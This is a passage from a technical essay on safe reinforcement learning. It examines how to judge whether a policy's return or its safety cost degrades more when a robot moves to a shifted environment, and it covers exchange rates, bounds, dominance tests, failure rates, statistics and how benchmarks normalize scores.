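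The scales in the previous section that divide both changes each imply an exchange rate between return and cost. Dividing the return loss by s and the cost rise by t gives the same ordering as counting each unit of cost as s/t units of return.

| Scale | Divisors, s and t | Implied rate, s/t | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range scale | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 | Return |
| Standard deviations | 40 and 20 | 2 | Return |
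| Headroom | 100 and 5 | 20 | Cost |
| Relative change | 800 and 20 | 40 | Cost |

The scales give different results because some have rates below 4 and others have rates above 4. A researcher who reports percentages for this robot in effect values one unsafe step at 40 points of return.

Mankowitz and colleagues use a weight of 1,000, which they describe as trading off return and overshoot equally. Their cost is an average per step and their episodes last 1,000 steps, so if an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the weight comes to one point of return per unsafe step, the same rate as the range scale. At this rate, the wet floor's overshoot is worth 25 points, about a fifth of the 120 points of lost return.

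### Problems with using the training multiplier

Replacing these arbitrary rates with λ gives an odd result for the invented policy, which takes 20 unsafe steps on the dry floor, below the limit of 25. If it is the best policy that meets the limit, loosening the limit would not increase reward, because any policy with higher reward and higher cost could already be mixed in without exceeding the limit. λ is then zero, which gives no weight to the 30 extra unsafe steps on the wet floor and would give none to 300.

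Mankowitz and colleagues saw this in practice. The multipliers of two agents quickly fell to zero because both agents satisfied the constraint in the nominal environment, but both did poorly on it when the simulated walker's thigh length changed. Multiplying their overshoot by the final λ would have given zero and hidden the problem.

A positive λ measures the trade-off between return and cost only near one cost limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and plotted return against cost. In the Circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20, then nearly flat. A limit of 10 would therefore assign a much higher λ to an unsafe step than a limit of 100, although the step is equally unsafe under both.

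Their curve for a hopping robot is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that. The best attainable return cannot follow such a curve, because a mix of low-cost and high-cost policies would earn a higher return at the same cost than the policies in the flat stretch. Part of the slope there probably reflects how well training worked, so even a measured slope may not be the true price.

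The λ in a training log is not always in points of return per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues, for example, rescale the gradients, the signals that adjust the policy, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. To convert their λ to those units, one would have to multiply it by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO software library, divides the whole penalized objective by λ + 1, but this is harmless because it leaves the ratio between reward and cost unchanged.

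Moving to a new environment also changes the price. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that suitable penalty coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which a shift alters. Suppose the price is 2 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet one, where avoiding hazards takes longer. The invented policy's break-even rate is 4, so its return degraded more at the dry-floor price and its cost degraded more at the wet-floor price. The theory gives no reason to prefer either price. Requiring a single policy to meet the limit in every environment in some set may not yield a single price either. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma) shows that the equivalence between penalized and constrained problems generally fails in that setting, so there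 may be no multiplier that can be read as a price.

Even the correct λ does not enforce the limit by itself. With λ = 2, the cautious policy scores 700 − 30 = 670 and the reckless one 900 − 230 = 670, so maximizing this score does not favor 15 unsafe steps over 115. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. No fixed weights on the regions ensure that it learns to do so.

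These difficulties all arise because the multiplier measures how much return an agent gives up to comply with a limit, which depends on the task and the machine. If engineers fit a warehouse robot with better brakes, it can avoid people without slowing down as much, so λ falls even though hitting someone is just as bad as before.

### An exchange rate from a person's judgement

In multi-attribute decision theory, which studies choices between options that differ in several respects, the rate comes from someone's preferences instead. An analyst asks the person to compare options until she finds two equally good. If a warehouse operator is indifferent between 800 points with 50 unsafe steps and 650 points with 20, she values avoiding those 30 extra steps at 150 points, or 5 points each.

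For the wet floor, we only need to ask the operator whether she would rather restore the return to 800 or the cost to 20. If she would rather restore the cost, then the rise in cost was the greater loss to her, and her average rate over those 30 steps is above 4.

Using one rate everywhere also assumes that the operator's rate is the same at every level of return and cost, and that she cares only about averages. These assumptions may not hold. For example, if an inspector closes the site after 25 unsafe steps, she might give up 100 points to avoid the 26th step and almost nothing to avoid the 50th. Decision theorists therefore replace the single rate with a curve for each quantity that shows how much each level is worth to her. Her choices restrict which curves are admissible, so the earlier objection that rescaling can produce any ordering no longer applies.

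A judged rate has an advantage over λ when the environment changes, since a wet floor does not alter how much the operator minds a collision. But the rate is hard to obtain if reward means little outside the simulator. An operator may know how much a late delivery matters to her, yet have no opinion about points for moving a metre closer to a shelf. Two operators can also disagree about the rate, and so may give different answers about which degraded more.

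Ding and colleagues connect the two kinds of rate. A user specifies how much she minds each relaxation of the limit, and the algorithm relaxes it until the return she requires for one more unit equals the return that unit would gain. Suppose she counts a relaxation of x steps as a loss of x²/10 points, so that her rate for the next step is x/5 points. With the cautious and reckless policies, an extra allowed step always gains 2 points, so the best relaxation is 10 steps, from 25 to 35, where λ equals her rate. *Resilient Constrained Learning* applies the same balance to constrained machine learning more generally. If someone had chosen a limit this way, we could read her rate at that limit from λ, but we can't do so when the limit is just a round number in a benchmark.

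Researchers can also set a rate using a rule based only on return. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and caps λ at the largest value that keeps the average return above 75% of its unpenalized level. In a simulated car task, no tested value met the rule, so the cap was 0.3, the value that came closest. The 75% threshold is a judgement about how much performance to sacrifice, and it doesn't depend on how serious the harm measured by the cost is.

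### How far a changed environment can move a total

The worst-case bound is based on the size of the shift and doesn't use preferences. Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and that a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Suppose also that the same policy runs in two environments, and that from every state the two next-state distributions share at least 1 − ε of their probability.

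Both runs begin in the same state, so at first they overlap completely. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t of the probability is still common to both. The common part earns the same reward in each environment. The rest can at worst earn 1 per step in one environment and 0 in the other. Adding up these differences over all steps, the two totals differ by at most

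Σ γ^t [1 − (1 − ε)^t] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives this bound, with a further term for changes in the reward function. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 50, so a 1% change per step can halve the highest possible total.

The older version of the theorem, the simulation lemma, gives γε/(1 − γ)², which is 99 for the same numbers. At ε = 0.02 it gives 198, although no two totals can differ by more than 100, because it counts the same misdirected probability more than once. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this version grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

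Small differences also build up in episodes of fixed length. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that after H steps the two state distributions differ by at most the smaller of Hε and 1. If we apply the overlap argument to the invented policy's undiscounted 1,000-step episodes, an ε of only 0.0003 could, in the worst case, account for its entire 120-point loss.

The derivation doesn't depend on the numbers being rewards, so the same bound applies to cost if cost per step is also between 0 and 1. If the ranges differ, each bound is proportional to its own range, and dividing each bound by its range makes them equal again. The worst-case theory therefore gives the range scale again, and on that scale it predicts no asymmetry between return and cost.

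Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible, and we can add a cost to it. In the nominal environment, a robot stays in state A forever, where it earns a reward of 1 per step and incurs no cost. In the shifted environment, it has a 1% chance per step of falling into state B, from which it never escapes. What happens next depends on B:

- If B gives no reward and a cost of 1 per step, return falls by about 50 and cost rises by about 50.
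- If B gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, return stays the same and cost rises by about 50.
- If B gives neither reward nor cost, return falls by about 50 and cost stays at zero.

The transition probabilities change by the same amount each time, so the size of the shift cannot tell us which quantity will degrade more.

Because a safe policy's nominal cost is low, changes in reward and cost that are equal on the range scale would still be a much larger percentage change in cost than in reward. Such percentages alone are therefore not evidence against the symmetry that the theory predicts.

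### SPiDR's bound on real cost

The overlap bound treats any difference in the next state as total. If a robot on a real floor lands one millimetre from where the simulator puts it, it is in a different state, and ε could be 1 even though the error is harmless. As and colleagues use a bound that accounts for distance. For a single simulator, their Lemma 4.1 becomes

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γ L_C D/(1 − γ).

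D measures how far apart the simulated and real next states are, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. It is a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move probability to turn the simulated distribution of next states into the real one. L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the cost value function, the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two starting states.

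The proof replaces real steps with simulated ones. If a robot takes one simulated step and then continues in the real environment, its next state is off by some distance, which changes its expected future cost by at most L_C times that distance. Adding up these discounted changes over the episode gives the factor γ/(1 − γ).

The same proof works for return if we replace L_C with the corresponding constant for future reward, L_J. The distance and the discount factor stay the same, so any difference between the bounds comes from the two constants. For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the next position is off by one millimetre on average. If L_C is 50 per metre, real cost can exceed simulated cost by up to 4.95. If L_J is 10 per metre, return can fall by up to 0.99. The two constants are comparable only if reward and cost have similar ranges per step.

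Sharp boundaries are one reason to expect a larger constant for cost. A reward for progress changes gradually as a robot moves, but a hazard's cost may go from 0 to 1 at its edge. Immediate cost rises at 10 per metre if the designers spread that change over 10 centimetres, and at 100 per metre if they spread it over one centimetre. If the cost truly jumps, no finite constant exists and the lemma's assumption fails. This is a serious restriction because many tasks count unsafe steps.

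Lasting consequences have a similar effect. Suppose a robot that slides into a ditch stays there, and every later step is unsafe. Near the edge, moving the robot one centimetre can then change its expected future cost from close to 0 to close to 100. Return would be just as sensitive to the robot's position if it could earn no more reward in the ditch, but less sensitive if it could still earn most of its reward there.

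Other tasks would reverse the comparison. If a robot earns reward only by fitting a plug into a socket, it needs precise positioning, while a cost for energy use changes smoothly, so L_J would probably be larger than L_C. The lemma therefore gives no general reason to expect cost to degrade more than reward, but it helps identify which features of a task to examine.

The constants are also hard to use as a scale. They describe the most sensitive states, including ones the policy may never visit, so a large L_C allows a large rise in cost without making one likely. As and colleagues note that L_C and the distance to the real environment are unknown in advance. Their algorithm instead uses the disagreement between several simulators, multiplied by a constant the user chooses.

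A policy can exceed its cost limit even when moving from simulation to reality changes return and cost equally. In an example by As and colleagues, an agent moves from its starting state into one of two states and stays there. One gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other gives neither. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent's best action reaches the rewarding state with probability 0.51 in simulation and 0.52 in reality. The policy's discounted cost is then 50.49 in simulation, exactly at the limit, and 51.48 in reality. Its return rises by the same 0.99, but it violates the constraint because its cost in simulation left no margin.

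## Comparisons that do not need a common scale

When the agent in As and colleagues' two-state example moved from simulation to reality, its return and its cost both went up. A higher return is an improvement, so we can tell that only the cost got worse without needing an exchange rate between the two. Several other comparisons also avoid choosing a scale, at least in part, by relying on something else, such as a pair of acceptable levels or a second policy.

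### When return holds and cost rises

Suppose the wet floor had raised the invented policy's return from 800 to 810 and its unsafe steps from 20 to 50. An increasing rescaling can resize these changes, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. Cost would therefore have degraded more than reward on every scale discussed so far, and under any other increasing rescaling.

For a similar reason, rescaling cannot remove the crossover that Loftus described. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives a medical example. In a large British study, users of one type of hormone therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of non-users among women of normal weight, but 0.67 times the risk among obese women. No rescaling of risk gives the therapy the same effect in both groups.

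Berrington de González and Cox add that such reversals are relatively rare, and that anyone who accepted only reversals as evidence would miss important differences. In the original wet floor example, return fell too, so the signs alone are not enough to make the comparison.

A difference in sign also doesn't explain why cost rose. The agent in the two-state example ended up more often in a state that gives both reward and cost. Similarly, a robot whose wheels grip better than they did in the simulator may drive faster, reach more goals and hit more obstacles. Its safety got worse, but it may still avoid hazards as well as before at any given speed.

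Rescaling each episode's cost before averaging can reverse the comparison. For example, when the policy went from 20 unsafe steps in every episode to none in 95% of them and 1,000 in the rest, its average cost rose but the average square root of its cost fell. According to Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, the order of two averages survives every increasing rescaling of the individual values exactly when one distribution first-order stochastically dominates the other. For a rise in cost, this means that for any number of unsafe steps, the share of episodes above it is at least as large in the shifted environment as in the nominal one.

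One can check this by plotting the shares. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend such plots, which they call performance profiles, for comparing algorithms. They report that dominance is rare in benchmarks with many tasks because the curves often cross.

Chen and colleagues propose comparing medians instead, since no increasing rescaling changes the order of two medians. That works for surveys of happiness, but it is dangerous for costs. The median cost of the policy above falls from 20 to 0, which makes the policy look perfectly safe.

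Stating how much curvature would overturn the result is more informative. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) does this for survey answers by measuring how far a rescaling departs from a straight line. For our policy, if an episode without unsafe steps counts as zero harm, average harm rises as long as an episode with 1,000 unsafe steps is more than 20 times as bad as one with 20. Most safety engineers would probably accept this condition.

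### Which level fails first

To test whether cost becomes unacceptable before return does, a researcher sets a minimum return and a cost limit, increases the shift step by step, and records which threshold the policy crosses first. Suppose a policy is tested on increasingly wet floors, with a minimum return of 700 and a cost limit of 25.

| Wetness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
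| Return | 800 | 790 | 770 | 745 | 715 | 680 |
| Unsafe steps | 20 | 23 | 28 | 34 | 41 | 50 |

Cost exceeds its limit at level 2 and return falls below its minimum at level 5, so safety fails first. Taking the logarithm or square root of both the average costs and the limit would not change this order. The numbering of the floors doesn't matter either, as long as each is wetter than the last. The comparison needs only a ranking of the environments, which is convenient because researchers often can't say how large a shift is. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing benchmarks for lacking a measure of distance between environments, and supplies one by adding random noise of a chosen size to a game's transition probabilities.

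The result depends on the two thresholds. If the operator needed a return of at least 795, return would fail at level 1, before cost. Thresholds are most convincing when they come from outside the experiment. Medicine has some, such as the blood glucose limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL that Kwon and colleagues use to define dangerously low and high blood sugar. A minimum return for a simulated robot is usually harder to justify.

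Nominal headroom matters as well. The policy began with 100 points of return to spare but only 5 unsafe steps, so cost may have failed first only because it started closer to its limit. An obvious remedy is to give return and cost equal headroom, but there are several ways to do that:

- On the range scale, 100 points of return correspond to 100 unsafe steps, which puts the cost limit at 120. Return then fails first, at level 5, and cost never fails.
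- In relative terms, 100 points are 12.5% of the nominal return. Allowing cost to rise by 12.5% puts its limit at 22.5, and cost fails first, at level 1.
- We could also set each level so that 5% of nominal episodes are worse. If that gives a minimum return of 735 and a cost limit of 60, return fails first, at level 4.

Equalizing headroom therefore brings back the choice of scale that the design was meant to avoid. Only the percentile version is unaffected by order-preserving rescalings, because the worst 5% of episodes remain the worst 5%. But its levels depend on how erratic the policy is, and an operator has little reason to care about them. I think it's better to keep the operator's levels and report the nominal headroom next to the result. We can then conclude that this policy, with these margins, becomes unsafe before it becomes useless. That is useful in practice, but it does not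 show that the floor damaged hazard avoidance more than task performance.

If only cost crosses its limit in the tests, we know that cost fails first, but if neither cost nor reward does, we know only that both failures lie beyond the tested range. *SafeExplorer* (2026) has a similar problem in counting how often a simulated robot falls before learning to reach a set level of performance. Runs that never reach that level give only a lower bound on the count, so the paper does not present its ranking on one task as a headline claim about which method falls least.

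The kind of shift can also affect whether a robot loses reward or violates its cost limit first. A wet floor may make it violate the limit first, while a weak battery may make it too slow to be useful without making it unsafe.

### A reference policy trained in the shifted environment

Some of the lost return may be nobody's fault. If a wet floor forces every careful robot to drive slowly, even a policy trained on it would earn less than 800. To separate this loss from poor transfer, we can train a reference policy in the shifted environment under the same cost limit. Write R* and C* for its return and cost there. Then

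- R0 − R1 = (R0 − R*) + (R* − R1), and
- C1 − C0 = (C* − C0) + (C1 − C*).

In each line, the first bracket compares the original policy in its home environment with the reference policy, and the second measures what went wrong in the transfer. Suppose the reference policy reaches a return of 660 with 25 unsafe steps on the wet floor.

| | Total change for the worse | Due to the floor | Due to poor transfer |
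|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 120 | 140 | −20 |
| Unsafe steps | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The transferred policy earns 20 points more than the reference policy but takes twice as many unsafe steps. Poor transfer therefore reduced safety without reducing return. This conclusion depends only on the signs of the two differences, so it holds under every increasing rescaling, although comparing the dry and wet floors directly did not establish it.

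If the reference policy had reached a return of 700, transfer would have reduced return by 20 points and added 25 unsafe steps, so the signs of the two changes would no longer settle the comparison. We could still say that transfer accounts for 17% of the lost return and 83% of the extra unsafe steps. Those shares don't depend on the units or zero points of return and cost, but they do change if we transform either scale nonlinearly.

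If the reference policy is the best one that meets the limit, the part of the return loss due to the floor is the loss that no policy within the limit could avoid. The corresponding part for cost is harder to interpret. The reference policy probably takes 25 unsafe steps because training pushes cost up to the limit, rather than because the floor makes them inevitable. A robot that stands still might take none. A rise in cost is unavoidable only when even the safest policy must incur it.

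Shifts can also make success impossible. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) moves the forbidden areas in a navigation task and tracks how often an agent reaches its goal safely. The paper warns against comparing these rates directly across layouts, because the highest achievable rate differs between them. That maximum would be zero if the forbidden areas blocked the whole path.

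A reference policy can be weak even after training. Bono and colleagues trained agents on 60 variants of the games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and tested some of them on variants with noisier rules. In several cases, agents trained without noise beat agents trained on the noisy variant itself. The agents trained without noise tended to do as well or better when both had explored similar situations during training. When a reference policy is this weak, the decomposition attributes to the environment a loss that a better policy would have avoided. In the example above, a return of 680 at a cost of 50 doesn't prove that the reference policy is weak, because the transferred policy broke the limit. If the transferred policy had met the limit and still earned more, the reference would clearly not be the best policy available.

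The other obstacle is practical. Researchers train policies in simulators before moving them to robots partly to avoid dangerous training on hardware, and Kwon and colleagues note that ethical constraints rule out retraining policies on patients by trial and error. The design therefore mostly suits transfer between simulators.

Existing studies mainly compare return, rather than cost, with the performance of reference policies. *Policy Transfer across Visual and Dynamics Domain Gaps via Iterative Grounding* (2021) scores a transfer method by where it falls between a policy from the old environment and one trained in the new environment. Its method closed more than half of that gap on all but one task. As and colleagues divide return by the best performance in the test environment but divide cost by its limit, so only their return score adjusts for a harder environment.

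### Failure probabilities

Return and cost are also easier to compare if we convert both to failure probabilities. An episode counts as a task failure if its return is below the acceptable minimum, and as a constraint failure if its cost is above the limit. Rescaling return or cost along with its threshold doesn't change these counts. For example, a delivery robot might have the following failure rates.

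| | Task failure | Constraint failure | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | 10% | 2% | |
| Shifted environment | 30% | 12% | |
| Rise in percentage points | 20 | 10 | Task |
| Ratio of failure rates | 3 | 6 | Constraint |
| Relative fall in success rate | 22% | 10% | Task |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 6.7 | Constraint |

Even with probabilities, absolute and relative measures still disagree, because constraint failures started from a much lower rate than task failures. An operator who minds every failed episode equally would naturally use the percentage-point rise. But if a constraint failure could injure someone while a task failure only delays a parcel, the operator again needs an exchange rate between the two kinds of failure.

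*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) offers a quick check. It studies treatments that affect two groups of patients differently, but the same arithmetic applies to two kinds of failure. It proves that if the ratio of failure rates and the ratio of success rates rank the two changes in the same order, then the difference in percentage points, the odds ratio and two measures based on hazard rates also rank them in that order. When Shannin and Brumback drew the four probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the two ratios gave different rankings one time in six, and they also do so in the delivery robot example.

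Suppose the invented policy's return follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 on both floors, while its cost follows an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. With a minimum return of 700 and a cost limit of 25, task failures rise from 0.6% to 69% of episodes and constraint failures from 29% to 61%. Both ratios show a larger change for task failure, so all of these measures do. Yet the policy's average cost exceeds its limit long before its average return falls below the minimum. Counting failed episodes and checking average cost against its limit can lead to opposite conclusions about the same robot, here because 29% of episodes already broke the limit on the dry floor even though the average met it.

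Probabilities also don't measure severity, since an episode with 26 unsafe steps and one with 1,000 each count as one failure. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a model in which every unsafe step carries some chance of ending the agent's "survival". Even with two states and two actions, the probability of survival can stay the same while expected cost grows without limit.

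Reporting severity alongside the failure rate solves much of the problem. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) counts episodes above the cost limit as violations and those above four times the limit as catastrophes. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports violation rate, average cost and excess cost separately. In one comparison, both sides had a violation rate of 13.7%, but their excess costs were 4.43 and 3.88.

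### Seeds, intervals and a map of the verdict

All of these comparisons use estimates, which are noisy in deep reinforcement learning. Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can produce very different policies. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from the results to simulate studies with only a few runs. They found that a reasonably certain median score required 50 to 100 runs, while most published papers on this benchmark used three to five.

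Testing the same trained policies in both environments, with the same starting positions and random disturbances, helps because much of the luck in a run then affects both results and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that with n seeds, pairing lowers the variance of the estimated change by 2/n times the covariance between the two results. In a simulated economy, Sharma estimated how a basic income affects a measure of wealth inequality. The estimate was −0.039, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Pairing increases the variance if the results are negatively correlated, for instance if policies that do well on dry floors do badly on wet ones. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) runs 14 robot policies on the same 8,000 pairs of unchanged and changed scenes, and reports both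 the change in percentage points and the share of the original success rate that remains.

To support a claim that cost degraded more than return, researchers need an interval for the difference between the two degradations, not just a separate interval for each. Suppose we train the invented policy five times and value an unsafe step at 5 points.

| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
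| Loss of return | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 120 |
| Extra unsafe steps | 15 | 24 | 30 | 37 | 44 | 30 |
| Extra unsafe steps × 5 | 75 | 120 | 150 | 185 | 220 | 150 |
| Difference | 15 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 30 |

The 95% interval is 61 to 179 for the loss of return and 80 to 220 for the rise in cost, converted to the same units. Although these intervals overlap heavily, cost degraded more than return in every run, and the interval for the difference is 18 to 42. Agarwal and colleagues advise computing intervals for differences when separate intervals overlap. The interval for the difference is narrow here because runs that lose more return also take more unsafe steps. If some runs instead became slow and safe while others stayed fast and unsafe, it would be wider than either separate interval.

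For results across several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the training runs within each task thousands of times and recomputes the result each time. Their intervals were reliable with 10 runs per task but too narrow with 3. In a comparison of degradations, each run's R0, R1, C0 and C1 should be resampled together, and any divisor estimated from the data, such as the nominal cost, must be recomputed for each resample. If the claim is about an algorithm, more episodes don't make up for too few training runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each of ten trained policies for 1,000 episodes, but bases its intervals on ten summaries, one per seed.

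Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs so that outliers don't dominate. This needs care when applied to cost, because the worst quarter may be the most important for safety. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) also point out that an interval for an average doesn't show how much runs vary. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of their runs with a common algorithm failed, and even the range of one standard deviation around the mean excluded the failures. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For cost, the 95th percentile shows how bad an unlucky training run can be.

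Estimating failure rates also takes many trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Comparing two degradations involves four rates instead of two, so detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the degradations takes roughly twice as many trials in each environment, unless pairing reduces the noise. Experiments on physical robots often have far fewer. One way to reduce the number of trials is to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear, using a test designed for this, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Another is to score partial progress, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does, though someone then has to decide how much each stage of the task is worth.

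None of this helps if researchers choose the scale after seeing the results. With five scales, at least one will often support the conclusion they hoped for. They should fix the cost limit, the minimum return, the steps of the shift and the main scale beforehand, and can also report what the other choices would have given. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes the general method, in which researchers carry out every reasonable analysis of the data and display the results with the choices behind them.

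For return and cost, a single plot can show much of this, with the cost limit on one axis and the exchange rate on the other. The color of each point shows whether lost return or cost overshoot accounts for more of the drop in penalized return. For the invented policy, the boundary between the two colors runs through these points.

| Cost limit | Increase in overshoot | Break-even exchange rate |
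|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 30 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 20 | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 or more | 0 | None |

Cost degraded more than return above the boundary, and less below it. A third color can mark the points where the interval for the difference includes zero. If we count the whole rise in cost in the five training runs, these points cover exchange rates from about 3.8 to 4.1. An operator who values an unsafe step at 10 points can see that cost degraded more under a limit of 30, but return degraded more under a limit of 40.

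## How benchmarks normalize scores and set the cost limit

This kind of plot leaves the reader to choose the cost limit and the exchange rate. Transfer studies more often take both from a benchmark, a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare algorithms. The benchmark's scoring rules include a cost limit and imply an exchange rate.

Benchmarks are useful here for their conventions on normalizing scores and setting the cost limit. Their results are poor evidence about degradation, because most benchmarks test each policy in the environment where it trained. In Safety Gym, for example, the layout of hazards changes in every episode, but Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing. They suggest moving agents from tasks with few hazards to tasks with many as future work.

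### Four scoring rules

To score agents in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues first train a reference agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that pursues reward and ignores cost. Let R_ref and C_ref be its final return and cost return on a task. Every other agent then gets three scores:

- return, R/R_ref
- violation, max(0, C − d)/max(0.000001, C_ref − d)
- cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training, divided by the same figure for PPO.

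PPO scores 1 on return, violation and cost rate if it exceeds the cost limit. Averaged over 18 tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO scored 0.24 on return and 0.026 on violation, so it gave up about three quarters of PPO's return to remove nearly all of the violation. The cost rate measures cost during training, so a later test in a new environment cannot change it.

The violation score depends heavily on how far the reference agent exceeds the cost limit. Ji and colleagues report raw scores for PPO on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a limit of 25. PPO exceeds the cost limit by about 919 unsafe steps when a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, but by only 8 when another four-legged robot pushes a box. With the Safety Gym formula, an agent that exceeds the cost limit by 10 steps would have a violation score of 0.01 on the running task and 1.3 on the pushing task.

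For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues keep R/R_ref for return but score cost as C/d, the limit multiple. PPO is the reference agent, so it always scores 1 on return, while its cost scores range from 1.3 to 38 across 26 tasks. PPO doesn't always earn the highest return. On a task where a simple robot pushes a box, PPO earned only 0.82 points and a constrained algorithm earned 4.35, for a score of 5.3. Losing half a point on that task would lower the score by 0.61. On the running task, where PPO earns about 5,900 points, the same loss would lower it by less than 0.0001.

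Ji and colleagues also summarize some algorithms by dividing their average return score by their average cost score. Halving the cost raises this ratio as much as doubling the return does, even when the cost is already within the limit. In their tables, by contrast, they don't count lower cost as better once it is within the limit.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, divides return and cost by the scores of a reference agent trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which also ignores cost. The return score is R/R_ref, capped at 1, and the cost score is C/C_ref. The cost limit doesn't appear in either formula because *GUARD* sets the target cost to zero. When some return scores are negative, it shifts all the values in the experiment above zero, based on the lowest one. An algorithm's return score can therefore depend on how badly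 another algorithm did.

The return score is capped at 1, unlike the cost score, so it can hide degradation. For example, if TRPO earns 900 points and a policy's return falls from 1,000 to 900, the policy's return score is 1 both before and after.

The offline benchmark of Liu and colleagues, known as DSRL, uses

- (R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) for return, and
- (C + ε)/(d + ε) for cost.

r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns observed on the task, not theoretical bounds. The formula in the paper multiplies the return score by 100, but the values in its tables are around 0 to 1. With a cost limit of zero, a policy that never acts unsafely has a cost score of exactly 1, and any higher score depends mostly on the size of the small constant ε.

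### The invented policy under all four

To score the invented policy, we assume that PPO and TRPO both reach a return of 900 with 115 unsafe steps on the dry floor, and that observed returns range from 100 to 900. The cost limit is 25, and ε is small enough to ignore. The table uses Safety Gym's violation score for cost, and its last column shows how many points of return equal one unsafe step under each convention.

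| Benchmark | Return score, dry to wet | Loss | Cost score, dry to wet | Rise | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 0.89 to 0.76 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.28 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.89 to 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.8 to 2 | 1.2 | 36 |
| GUARD | 0.89 to 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.26 | 7.8 |
| DSRL | 0.88 to 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.8 to 2 | 1.2 | 32 |

Cost degrades more than return under all four conventions, though return degraded four times as much as cost on the range scale. The conventions agree because all four benchmarks happen to imply a rate above this policy's break-even rate of 4 (4.8 if we count only overshoot), so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

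The conclusion from Safety Gym and GUARD would reverse if the reference agent took 940 unsafe steps instead of 115, which is about what PPO takes on the running task. The cost scores would then rise by only 0.03 in both benchmarks. The wet floor would have the same effect on the policy, but the scores would be divided by a different agent's cost.

Researchers who use a reference agent in a transfer study must also decide where to train it. Suppose TRPO, trained on the wet floor, reaches a return of 700 with 300 unsafe steps. Dividing the invented policy's wet-floor results by these values gives a return score of 0.97 and a cost score of 0.17. Its return score rises and its cost score falls slightly, although its return fell by 120 and it took 30 more unsafe steps. The new scores show that the policy does well for such a difficult floor, but not how much it degraded.

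This affects how to read an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They trained algorithms in one environment with eight static hazards and in another with eight "ghosts" that move towards the robot. TRPO's raw cost was higher with ghosts for every type of robot. Most of the safe algorithms had a lower cost relative to TRPO's with ghosts than with static hazards, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that these algorithms are resilient to harder constraints. But the ratio also falls if an algorithm's cost doubles while TRPO's triples. One would need the raw costs to tell whether the robots touched fewer ghosts than hazards.

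### Two scores on one axis

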